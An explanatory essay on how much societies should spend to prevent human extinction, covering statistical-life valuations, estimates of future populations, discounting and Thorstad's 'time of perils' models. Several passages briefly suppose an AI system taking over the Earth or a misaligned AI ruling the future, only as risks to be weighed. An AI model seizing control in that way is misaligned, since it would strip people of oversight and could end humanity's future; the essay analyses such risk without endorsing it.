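Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from existing. The standard argument for preventing it rests mainly on the loss of future generations. The loss of people alive today is easier to measure, because governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths.

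### What it is worth to protect people alive now

The method uses the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death slightly, either by asking them or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks, not the price of a particular person's life, and hardly anyone would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

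The same arithmetic applies to extinction. A programme that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would prevent 330 expected deaths among 330 million Americans. If each death prevented is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth $3.3 billion. The United States could spend that much before the cost exceeded the benefit to its living citizens, without counting any benefit to foreigners or to people not yet born.

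The figure gives strange results when the risk is not small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about whether a court should stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth, multiplies $5 million per life by a world population of about six billion. The total is $30 quadrillion, which is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year and more than anyone could pay. The calculation makes sense only for small changes in risk, which are what most proposals offer.

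In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a package of measures they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. The package includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. They assume it would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

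That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley reduce this by 7 per cent a year, because the government would pay at the start and they count the benefit only at the end. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. With the assumptions they consider most reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

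The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call this a low bar and ask readers to imagine many possible versions of the present world, with the package preventing a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They offer little other evidence for the number. They also rely on Ord's estimates, which they combine into a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade, so the package would have to remove roughly a twentieth of the risk. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove more than half of it, which is much harder to believe.

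Part of Shulman and Thornley's case doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

### How much to spend on AI risk

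Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. He starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of them. He accepts that this may not have been the right amount. But if AI is at least as dangerous, spending a few per cent of GDP on safety is not outlandish.

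A rough version of his model multiplies three numbers. He puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent, values the rest of an average American's life at 180 times a year's consumption, and supposes that spending 1 per cent more on safety would reduce the risk by 0.01 per cent of its size. The product, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, is 1.8 per cent, which is roughly the share of GDP worth spending on safety.

The full model gives a much higher answer. In the baseline, Jones assumes that half the risk can be removed, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. Because these inputs are uncertain, he ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations, and zero in 33 per cent.

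All these results give future generations no weight. If Jones counts a future population as large as the present one, the baseline rises to 29.5 per cent.

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is small or when money does little to reduce it. With the model's other inputs at their baseline values, a risk of 0.1 per cent is low enough. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI is about 0.05 per cent a decade if the risk is spread evenly, so someone who agreed with them could use the model to argue against spending anything. No one has good data on how much money reduces the risk, so Jones tries almost every possible value.

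So more spending can be justified without counting future people, but only if the estimated risk is fairly high and there is good evidence that a particular measure works. Future people matter more to the case for projects that do little for anyone alive, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. Counting future people also affects how much sacrifice is worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley think a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to accept extreme sacrifices today, including cuts to pensions and medical care, for tiny reductions in risk. They expect voters to reject this, and argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

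### How many people might live in the future

Researchers estimate the number of future people by multiplying the number of centuries humanity might last by the number of lives in each century. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) first supposes that humans never leave the Earth. Newberry assumes that humanity lasts another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, and that the population stays at the 11 billion the United Nations projected for 2100. If each person lives for about a century, ten thousand centuries contain 110 trillion lives, or about 10<sup>14</sup>. That is around a thousand times as many people as have ever lived.

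Greaves and Tarsney's lower-end figure, 10<sup>16</sup>, is a hundred times larger, but a small chance of a much bigger future is enough to produce it. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a 1 per cent chance that a trillion people live in each century for 100 million years. That future would contain 10<sup>18</sup> lives, and 1 per cent of that is 10<sup>16</sup>. Bad possibilities have much less effect on the average, since even a 50 per cent chance that no more people are ever born only halves it.

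In their working paper, Greaves and Tarsney say that only about 10<sup>8</sup> of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives fall within the next hundred years. This looks like a slip, since more than 10<sup>8</sup> babies are born every year. A figure near 10<sup>10</sup> is more realistic, but even then only about one in a million of the lives would fall in the next century.

Settling space would make the number of future lives far larger. The Sun gives out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, and Newberry calculates that a civilisation using all of it until the Sun ages could contain around 10<sup>27</sup> lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10<sup>24</sup> as their main estimate of the expected number of future beings, including any conscious digital minds. They also test their argument with 10<sup>14</sup>, for readers who find the larger estimates too speculative.

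The number could also be much smaller. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears of only 30 billion future people if low birth rates continue to shrink the population. The table shows what each figure implies for a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk.

| Whose lives count | Number of lives | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
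| People alive today | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 8,000 |
| Future people, if birth rates stay low (Geruso and Spears) | 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 30,000 |
| Future people, if humanity spends a million years on Earth (Newberry) | 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 million |
| Future people, lower-end estimate (Greaves and Tarsney) | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10 billion |
| Future people, main estimate (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |

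The choice between these rows can change what is worth funding. Bed nets save about 0.025 lives for every $100. At the low estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, Greaves and MacAskill calculate that $100 spent on preparing for pandemics would save about 0.02 lives, and that searching for the remaining large asteroids, their best-measured example, would save far fewer. Only work on AI, their most speculative example, clearly beats the nets, at 100 lives for every $100. But that figure assumes at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent at least one in a hundred such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

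The larger figures in the table also depend on the assumption that if humanity survives the present danger, it will last for a very long time. The next section examines this assumption.

### Whether people who never exist lose anything

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives a similar estimate of about 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, and then asks about their loss, "a cost to whom?" If everyone died tomorrow, the people who would have been born later would never exist to suffer that loss.

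According to the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so extinction is worse than eight billion deaths by the amount of wellbeing the future would have contained.

The best-known problem for the total view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with wonderful lives, at 100 units of wellbeing each, have a total of one trillion units. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher. Many people find this unbelievable. They may also doubt that creating a happy person is like saving one, since few of us see a couple's decision not to have a child as comparable to a death.

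A strict person-affecting view avoids both results, because it counts extinction as a loss only to the people who die in it. On that view, the cost-benefit calculations above would cover most of what is at stake.

The main difficulty for this view is the non-identity problem, which also comes from Parfit. Suppose a government chooses a cheap source of energy that will badly damage the climate in 200 years. Its choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries the people alive are entirely different from those who would have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, the government has made none of them worse off, because they would not have existed otherwise. On a strict person-affecting view, there is therefore nothing wrong with the damage done to them.

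Defenders have revised the view to deal with such cases, for instance by comparing how well off people are in each outcome even when the outcomes contain different people. Elliott Thornley argues in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that every version has implausible consequences.

Person-affecting views also have a problem with miserable lives. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child who would know nothing but agony. If a person-affecting view accepts this but still gives no weight to creating happy lives, then future suffering counts against humanity's survival and future happiness cannot offset it. A painless end to the species could then be an improvement merely because a few future people would otherwise suffer terribly.

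Neither view is comfortable, but people can reject the total view and still give future lives some value. The Australian Treasury's public lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) takes roughly this position, saying it is hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value at all. Even if each future life counted for only a thousandth of a present one, 10<sup>16</sup> of them would outweigh everyone alive today more than a thousand times over. To avoid this conclusion, a critic would have to give future people no weight, or hold that the value of extra lives levels off as their number grows.

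The dispute is less important for catastrophes that leave people alive, such as permanent rule by a dictator or a misaligned AI system. Greaves and MacAskill point out that such a future might still contain vast numbers of conscious beings. The loss would be how badly their lives went, though a strict person-affecting view again has trouble explaining why that is a loss.

### Unfinished projects and inherited culture

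People also have reasons other than total wellbeing to want humanity to survive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be horrified and would lose interest in much of what they do. For example, there would be little point in starting research into a cancer treatment that needed decades of work. If he is right, people alive today depend on later generations to give many of their activities a purpose.

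Other reasons concern earlier generations. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of extinction risk, starts from the idea that extinction would be a greater loss than all the individual deaths combined, partly because human history and heritage would disappear too. Ord borrows the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and those not yet born. Past generations built up languages, sciences and institutions and passed them on, so a generation that let all of it end would fail them as well as its descendants.

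These reasons explain why extinction could be a tragedy even if nobody suffered, for example if everyone stopped having children. They also bear on whether AI successors could replace humanity. Happy successors that knew nothing of human culture might satisfy the total view, but they would not carry on anything people had begun.

But these reasons don't grow in proportion to the number of future lives. Someone who wants today's science to continue has a strong reason to want humanity to survive the next few centuries, but no obvious reason to care a thousand times more about a future that is a thousand times longer. These reasons therefore make extinction worse than the deaths alone would make it, but they don't support the enormous figures in the table.

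### Whether later lives count for less

Economists usually give future benefits less weight the later they come, a practice called discounting. Discounting reduced Shulman and Thornley's figure from $1.27 trillion to $646 billion.

There are good reasons to discount future money. $100 invested at 5 per cent a year grows to about $163 in ten years, so a promise of $163 in ten years is worth about $100 now. People in the future will also probably be richer, so an extra dollar will make less difference to them. And people tend to prefer a benefit today to the same benefit later.

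The first two reasons don't apply to lives. We can't invest a life to get more lives later, and a person's death is no less bad because they are rich. The remaining reason is impatience. People may be entitled to be impatient about their own pleasures, but that hardly shows that a stranger's death matters less because it happens in a later century. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* names Sidgwick, Parfit and the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey among those who defend giving equal weight to people at different times.

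At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one life today counts for as much as about 39 billion lives (1.05<sup>500</sup>) 500 years from now. A government that discounted lives at this rate would let everyone alive in the 2520s die to save one person now. The Australian Treasury lecture applies the same reasoning to the past, where it makes Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all eight billion people alive today. Lower rates produce less absurd results, but their effect over 500 years is still large. One life today would count for as much as about 20,000 later ones at 2 per cent, and about 145 at 1 per cent.

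Discounting removes most of the value that longtermists see in the future. Newberry's Earth-bound scenario has about 110 million new lives a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a million years of these lives would count for about as much as 20 years' worth today, or 2.2 billion lives, which is fewer than the number of people already alive.

It is hard to object to discounting future wellbeing for the chance that humanity dies out first and future people never exist. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that if the yearly chance of extinction is constant, it is appropriate to discount future wellbeing by that chance each year. With a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting 500 years, so a benefit to people living then is worth about 61 per cent as much in expectation as the same benefit today. This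 discount does not imply that their lives are less important.

Analysts also have to be careful when they discount the future for extinction risk. The US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis recommended a discount rate of 1.1 per cent for the longest periods. If that whole rate reflected the annual risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving 500 years. An analyst evaluating a policy to reduce the risk also can't treat the risk as fixed, because a successful policy would lower the discount rate.

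Taking the risk of extinction seriously could make people less willing to pay to prevent it. According to *The Paradox of Doom*, this risk always makes people more impatient, since it is better to consume early if everything may soon end. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill their children too.

### Whether the future will be good

Multiplying a huge number of lives by a reduction in risk gives a huge benefit only if those lives are good on average. Greaves and MacAskill state this assumption, but some philosophers reject it. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and people who prioritize preventing suffering may think a future with a great deal of both happiness and misery is worse than no future at all.

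Counting animals' welfare makes the assumption harder to defend. The Australian Treasury lecture reports that there may be between 1,000 and 100,000 sentient vertebrates for every human. It cites an argument by O'Brien that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, and that the total welfare of animals on Earth may already be negative. People also keep enormous numbers of farm animals in poor conditions. If future people created digital minds that could suffer, they might treat those minds no better.

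Kruus makes a different objection, that we may have no idea whether the distant future will be good or bad. Kruus distinguishes a strong and a weak form of this "axiological cluelessness", or cluelessness about value. In the strong form, we know nothing about the value of the world thousands or millions of years from now. In the weak form, we know so little that we should take our ignorance into account when making decisions.

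Long-range forecasts have a poor record. Philip Tetlock studied political and economic experts for 20 years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. Demographers and climate scientists rarely look much more than a century ahead. Longtermists, by contrast, assume that people will on average have good lives for millions of years.

Kruus argues that if we know nothing about the far future, we should consider a bad future exactly as likely as a good one of the same size. The two would cancel out, so the expected value of the far future would be zero, and preventing extinction would matter only for the people it would kill.

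Counting only people alive now would make a large difference to charities. Millett and Snyder-Beattie proposed spending $250 billion on health systems, which they assumed would remove 1 per cent of the existential risk from biology. If that risk is 2 per cent this century, the programme costs about 12.5 cents per year of life saved when future lives count in full, and about $3,100 when only people alive now count. (Kruus's own table gives about $32 instead of $3,100, apparently because it multiplies by the 99 per cent of the risk that would remain rather than the 1 per cent removed.) The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. A rich government might still find $3,100 cheap, since Shulman and Thornley treat $100,000 for a year of healthy life as a reasonable limit. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower estimates of the risk, the cost would be more than $400,000.

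The weak form does much less damage to the argument. Suppose the future will contain 10<sup>16</sup> lives and has a 51 per cent chance of being good and a 49 per cent chance of being equally bad. Its expected value is then 2 per cent of that of a future certain to be good. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would still be worth 200 million lives, but this depends on a two-percentage-point difference that nobody can measure.

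The strong form seems too strong. We can have evidence about whether people will enjoy their lives in a million years even if we can't predict what they will do. People generally try to make their own lives better, and hardly anyone tries to bring about misery for its own sake. This tendency casts doubt on Kruus's assumption that every possible utopia has an equally likely dystopia to match it. Over the past two centuries, lifespans have also grown much longer, and people have lost far fewer children to disease.

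The strongest reason to doubt that the future will be good is that people can pursue their own good while ignoring the suffering they cause to others, as they do on factory farms. Its value may therefore depend less on how well people look after themselves than on how they treat those with no power over them. Kruus also notes that natural selection can favour painful experiences, so evolution does not guarantee that life will be pleasant.

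Survival at least leaves room for improvement. The Treasury lecture points out that future humans may be able to reduce the suffering of wild animals, which nothing else on Earth is likely to do. People who found that their civilisation did more harm than good could try to change it, but only if they were still free to do so. In a locked-in dictatorship, or a world run by AI systems indifferent to suffering, survival might prolong the harm.

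## Why the value of cutting risk now depends on risk later

Preventing an existential catastrophe this century secures a long future only if no later catastrophe destroys it. The standard argument treats that whole future as at stake today. But anyone who thinks AI and engineered pathogens make this century very dangerous needs a reason to expect later centuries, with still more powerful technology, to be much safer. If they aren't, humanity probably has a short future whatever people do now, and protecting it is worth far less.

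Thorstad has developed this objection furthest. He uses a simple model, which *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He accepts both the total view and the use of expected value for the sake of argument, so longtermists can't dismiss his conclusion as a disagreement about ethics.

### If the danger never passes

The model assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity then has a chance of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)<sup>2</sup> of surviving the next as well, and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of all these terms:

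v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 per cent, a little above Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, the future is worth 4v, as much as four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999v.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, a total of v/r. The value of the cut is the product of the two, fv, which does not depend on r.

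For example, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. Survival is then worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. Cutting a 2 per cent risk by a tenth raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it proportionally shortens the future that would be saved. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

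A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent.

A tenth of a century of human life is still an enormous benefit, but these results can reverse the earlier comparison between bed nets and research on preventing extinction. A billion dollars spent on nets saves about 250,000 lives, while the same sum spent on research lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If there are 11 billion lives a century and a permanent 20 per cent risk of extinction per century, surviving this century is worth 55 billion lives. The research is then worth a millionth of that, or 55,000 lives, so the nets do more good. With a permanent risk of 0.1 per cent, the research is worth 11 million lives, far more than the nets would save.

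### Growing value and lasting protection

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because they may contain more people with better lives. Thorstad tries several rates of growth in *High risk, low reward*. The tenth century from now is worth 10 times v under linear growth, 100 times v under quadratic growth, and 1,000 times v under cubic growth. Growth would be roughly cubic if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. The table shows what a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth.

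| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes the cut more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger on optimists' estimates of risk than on pessimists'. If value grows linearly, the cut is worth fv/r, so a hundredfold increase in risk makes it a hundred times less valuable. If value grows quadratically, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r<sup>2</sup>, and the same increase in risk makes it about 10,000 times less valuable.

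Value might also jump instead of climbing steadily, which is a serious gap in Thorstad's case. A civilisation using most of the Sun's energy could support around a billion times as many people as the Earth does. If every century after the next five were worth a billion times v, cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent would be worth more than 30 million v, even if the risk stayed at 20 per cent in every later century. Thorstad would reply that the population is unlikely to grow that large, which is a claim about population rather than risk.

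People might also protect later centuries, for instance by founding institutions that last. In the simple model, removing all risk for ten centuries is worth 10v. If the risk starts at 20 per cent a century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth only about 0.56v. Even a permanent 90 per cent cut is worth only 45v, because it leaves a risk of 2 per cent a century, and few civilisations would survive that for long.

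### If the danger is short

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation might pass through a "time of perils", when it has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. To model this, suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, s, for good. A cut of f in this century's risk is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + f × r × (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × v(1 − s)/s

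The term before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than fv. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the second dangerous century, so the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. The safe future is worth 999v, which makes the cut worth about 16v, or 160 times as much as in the simple model.

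| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only 0.1v again. Humanity would have about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving that long, so slightly reducing the risk at the start hardly matters. Thorstad compares two people who could expect long lives if they survived a period of danger. One has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and should do a great deal to survive it. The other faces the same chance every day for a year, so will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

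High risk today therefore makes prevention astronomically valuable only if we expect risk to be low later. If we do, a higher present risk can strengthen the case. If risk stays high for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent per century, the cut is worth about 9v when the present risk is 10 per cent and 16v when it is 20 per cent.

### Whether humanity will grow wiser

Sagan warned that if people keep gaining power without wisdom, "we will surely destroy ourselves". Ord builds on this idea by treating humanity as a single agent in its infancy that might acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity as it matures.

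Thorstad doubts that such virtues could lower the risk far enough, since a fall from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent is a two-hundredfold reduction. Suppose a country with 5 per cent of the world's people cares only about its own citizens. If it joined a world government that cared about everyone, preventing extinction would become at most 20 times as important to it. Governments could become more patient by appointing commissioners for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

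This calculation covers only how much more a united world would care. Unity might also remove some causes of danger, since countries build weapons and rush out new technology partly because they fear one another, so the reduction in risk could be larger than Thorstad allows. But neither Sagan nor Ord explains why we should expect unity within a few centuries, and a bad world government would have no rivals to check it.

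### Whether rich societies will buy safety

Economists have a more detailed reason to expect the risk to fall. Some economists think pollution follows an "environmental Kuznets curve", rising as a country industrialises and falling once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about further income. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk might follow the same path. He also warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if economic growth greatly increases the risk and the returns to research diminish quickly.

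*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) developed the idea into a newer model, in which better technology lets people consume more but also raises the yearly risk. Society can lower the risk by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a dangerous production method or paying for pandemic detection. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to give up and discounts the future much as is standard in economic policy.

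At first people are poor and extra consumption matters a great deal, so the planner gives up none of it to reduce risk. As people get richer, another dollar adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. The planner then gives up a growing share of possible consumption, and the risk starts to fall.

Whether the risk falls fast enough depends mainly on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner weighs the benefit of consuming 1 per cent more against the added danger, which is proportional to the risk multiplied by the value of civilisation. If γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of civilisation levels off. The benefit and the danger can then balance only if the risk also shrinks towards zero, which gives humanity some chance of never destroying itself. If γ is below 1, the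 benefit and the value of civilisation grow together, the risk settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is certain in the end. Catastrophe is also certain if γ is exactly 1, because the risk falls too slowly.

In an illustration with γ at 1.5, a typical value in economics, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today and rises for about another 25 years before falling. With these inputs, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. In the long run, the risk would halve only about every 170 years, so this time of perils would last for centuries.

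Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's original model one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that it makes consumption the source of danger, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered pathogens blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model, in which technology raises the risk directly, avoids this criticism. But it also assumes that a richer society can always reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and spending the extra on safety. Thorstad gives a case where that might fail. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it, so buying more protection could add to the danger.

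His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the planner acts for all of humanity, whereas real countries would each prefer that someone else paid for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also names lack of coordination as something that could stop the risk from falling. Carl Shulman, commenting on Aschenbrenner's 2019 forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that rivalry and fear of conquest drive the risk more than the level of consumption does. Several rich countries have nuclear arsenals, which no sensible planner for the whole world would build.

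Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates what people give up for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending that also prevents smaller disasters. They still accept that actual policy may be far from optimal. Their model gives a reason to expect societies to choose more safety as they get richer, but not to expect them to choose enough.

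### Whether faster progress shortens the danger

If humanity is in a time of perils, moving through it faster might be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this depends on where the danger comes from. State risk comes from living with a dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, and builds up over time. Faster progress reduces the time spent at each dangerous stage. In their illustration, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping all progress would eventually make catastrophe certain, because the present risk would continue forever.

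Transition risk comes from developing something new. If each experiment carries its own risk, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but going faster increases it if running many experiments at once makes each more dangerous.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage from that version reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, this rate may be finite but is positive if there is any state risk at all. The newsletter goes too far in treating the result as a case against slowing down, because the 2024 version expressly states that it is not an argument against regulating risky technology. The result concerns the overall pace of progress, and people can often speed up vaccines without speeding up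 the engineering of pathogens.

AI probably involves both kinds of risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that slowing AI development adds months of danger from existing models but doesn't change the danger of each step to a stronger model. Delay therefore helps only if people use the time to make those models and steps safer. In one of Gan's scenarios, developing AI at full speed leads to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 8 per cent if a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the original schedule from a later start. These numbers come from a forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

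### Whether settling space would protect humanity

A disaster on one planet need not kill people on another, so some writers expect the danger to end once humanity has spread beyond the Earth. Thorstad agrees that this would protect against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only about one in 10,000 this century, so removing it would barely change his estimate of the total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop an AI system able to take over the Earth, or that people who had released a deadly pathogen would be unable to carry it there.

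The political theorist Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that not every settlement would have to survive. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from its civilisation, and might cut off all communication to keep out hostile AI and dangerous ideas. Long distances would give them time to see an attack coming, and others would have little reason to attack them. If there were enough settlements, a minority of survivors could still have a vast future.

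Readers of Rendall's post pointed out that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, so distances within the solar system offer little protection from a capable AI. Early settlements would also be fragile and might depend on supplies from Earth. One reader thought spreading out could even increase the risk, because any one settlement might invent something that destroyed them all.

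The benefit of having more settlements depends on whether they fail independently. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 per cent chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. If there were also a 1 per cent chance of something that killed everyone in every settlement, the total risk would be about 1 per cent, however many more were added. Rendall's hermit settlements would help because they might escape such a common cause.

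The larger difficulty is that safe settlements may take too long to build. If they took ten centuries and the risk stayed at 20 per cent a century until then, humanity would have about an 11 per cent chance of lasting long enough. The prospect of space settlement therefore gives people more reason to value cutting risk now if they already think the near-term risk is fairly low.

### Whether AI could end the danger

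One reason for optimism is that AI might manage the other risks. Bostrom has suggested that a single authority with superintelligent AI could prevent wars, watch for new diseases and stop anyone from building dangerous technology. Thorstad leaves this possibility out of *High risk, low reward* because he thinks it raises too many questions for a single paper. Rendall thinks the omission puts "a big asterisk" on Thorstad's argument.

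AI may also be a danger that people face only once. If they build superintelligent systems that turn out to share human values, the risk of a takeover might not return every century. But to secure a long future, AI would also have to reduce the other risks and keep them low. Ord's total of 1 in 6 includes 1 in 10 for AI, which leaves about 7 per cent for everything else. If that risk recurred every century, the future would be worth only about 13v.

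Nobody has shown that the risk will fall, but longtermists don't need to be confident that it will. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after two dangerous centuries, and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent for ever. A 10 per cent cut in risk now is worth 160v in the first case and 0.1v in the second, or about 16v on average. A critic would have to be nearly certain that lasting safety is impossible to bring that average close to 0.1v.

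This is the best reply to Thorstad's model, but it makes the standard case for prevention depend on a speculative claim about the distant future as well as evidence of danger today. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has less reason to accept that claim, and the less probable the claim is, the more the argument relies on unlikely outcomes with enormous value. Relying on AI for safety could also lead to a different kind of catastrophe, because an authority powerful enough to prevent all the others could itself become permanent and oppressive.

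### Disputes over the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that published calculations exaggerate the value of prevention even without considering a time of perils. The three mistakes he alleges are confusing the risk in one century with the total risk over all time, ignoring other dangers, and assuming that the future population will be as large as possible.

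His example of confusion about total risk comes from Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives in total. Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. That figure is right only if humanity, once saved, survives for the whole billion years. The risk in every century would have to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20 per cent.

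Later generations would also have to cooperate. If people today run a one-in-ten risk and want the average per generation to be one in a million, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all. Today's generation cannot supervise or punish them.

Defenders answer that humanity might reach a state where the risk is practically zero, perhaps with AI's help, and that even a modest chance of this keeps the expected future very large. Some estimates of future lives already allow for failure. In the earlier example, Greaves and MacAskill give humanity only a 1 per cent chance of a huge future lasting 100 million years. But with a constant risk of 20 per cent, the chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. Such estimates therefore depend on the risk falling, and Thorstad is right that the arithmetic alone can't show that it will.

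Thorstad returns to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion health programme to show the effect of other dangers. The programme would save a year of life for about 12.5 cents if the biological risk were 2 per cent a century. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20 per cent a century, humanity could survive disease and still die out from something else, so the cost of saving a year of life rises to $50, even if the programme reduces biological risk in every future century. If it reduces that risk only in this century, the cost is $250.

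That is more than the $100 or so that the best global health charities need, so a donor might prefer those charities, but it would still be a bargain for a rich government. Other dangers weaken the case for public spending on prevention much less than they weaken the claim that prevention beats every alternative.

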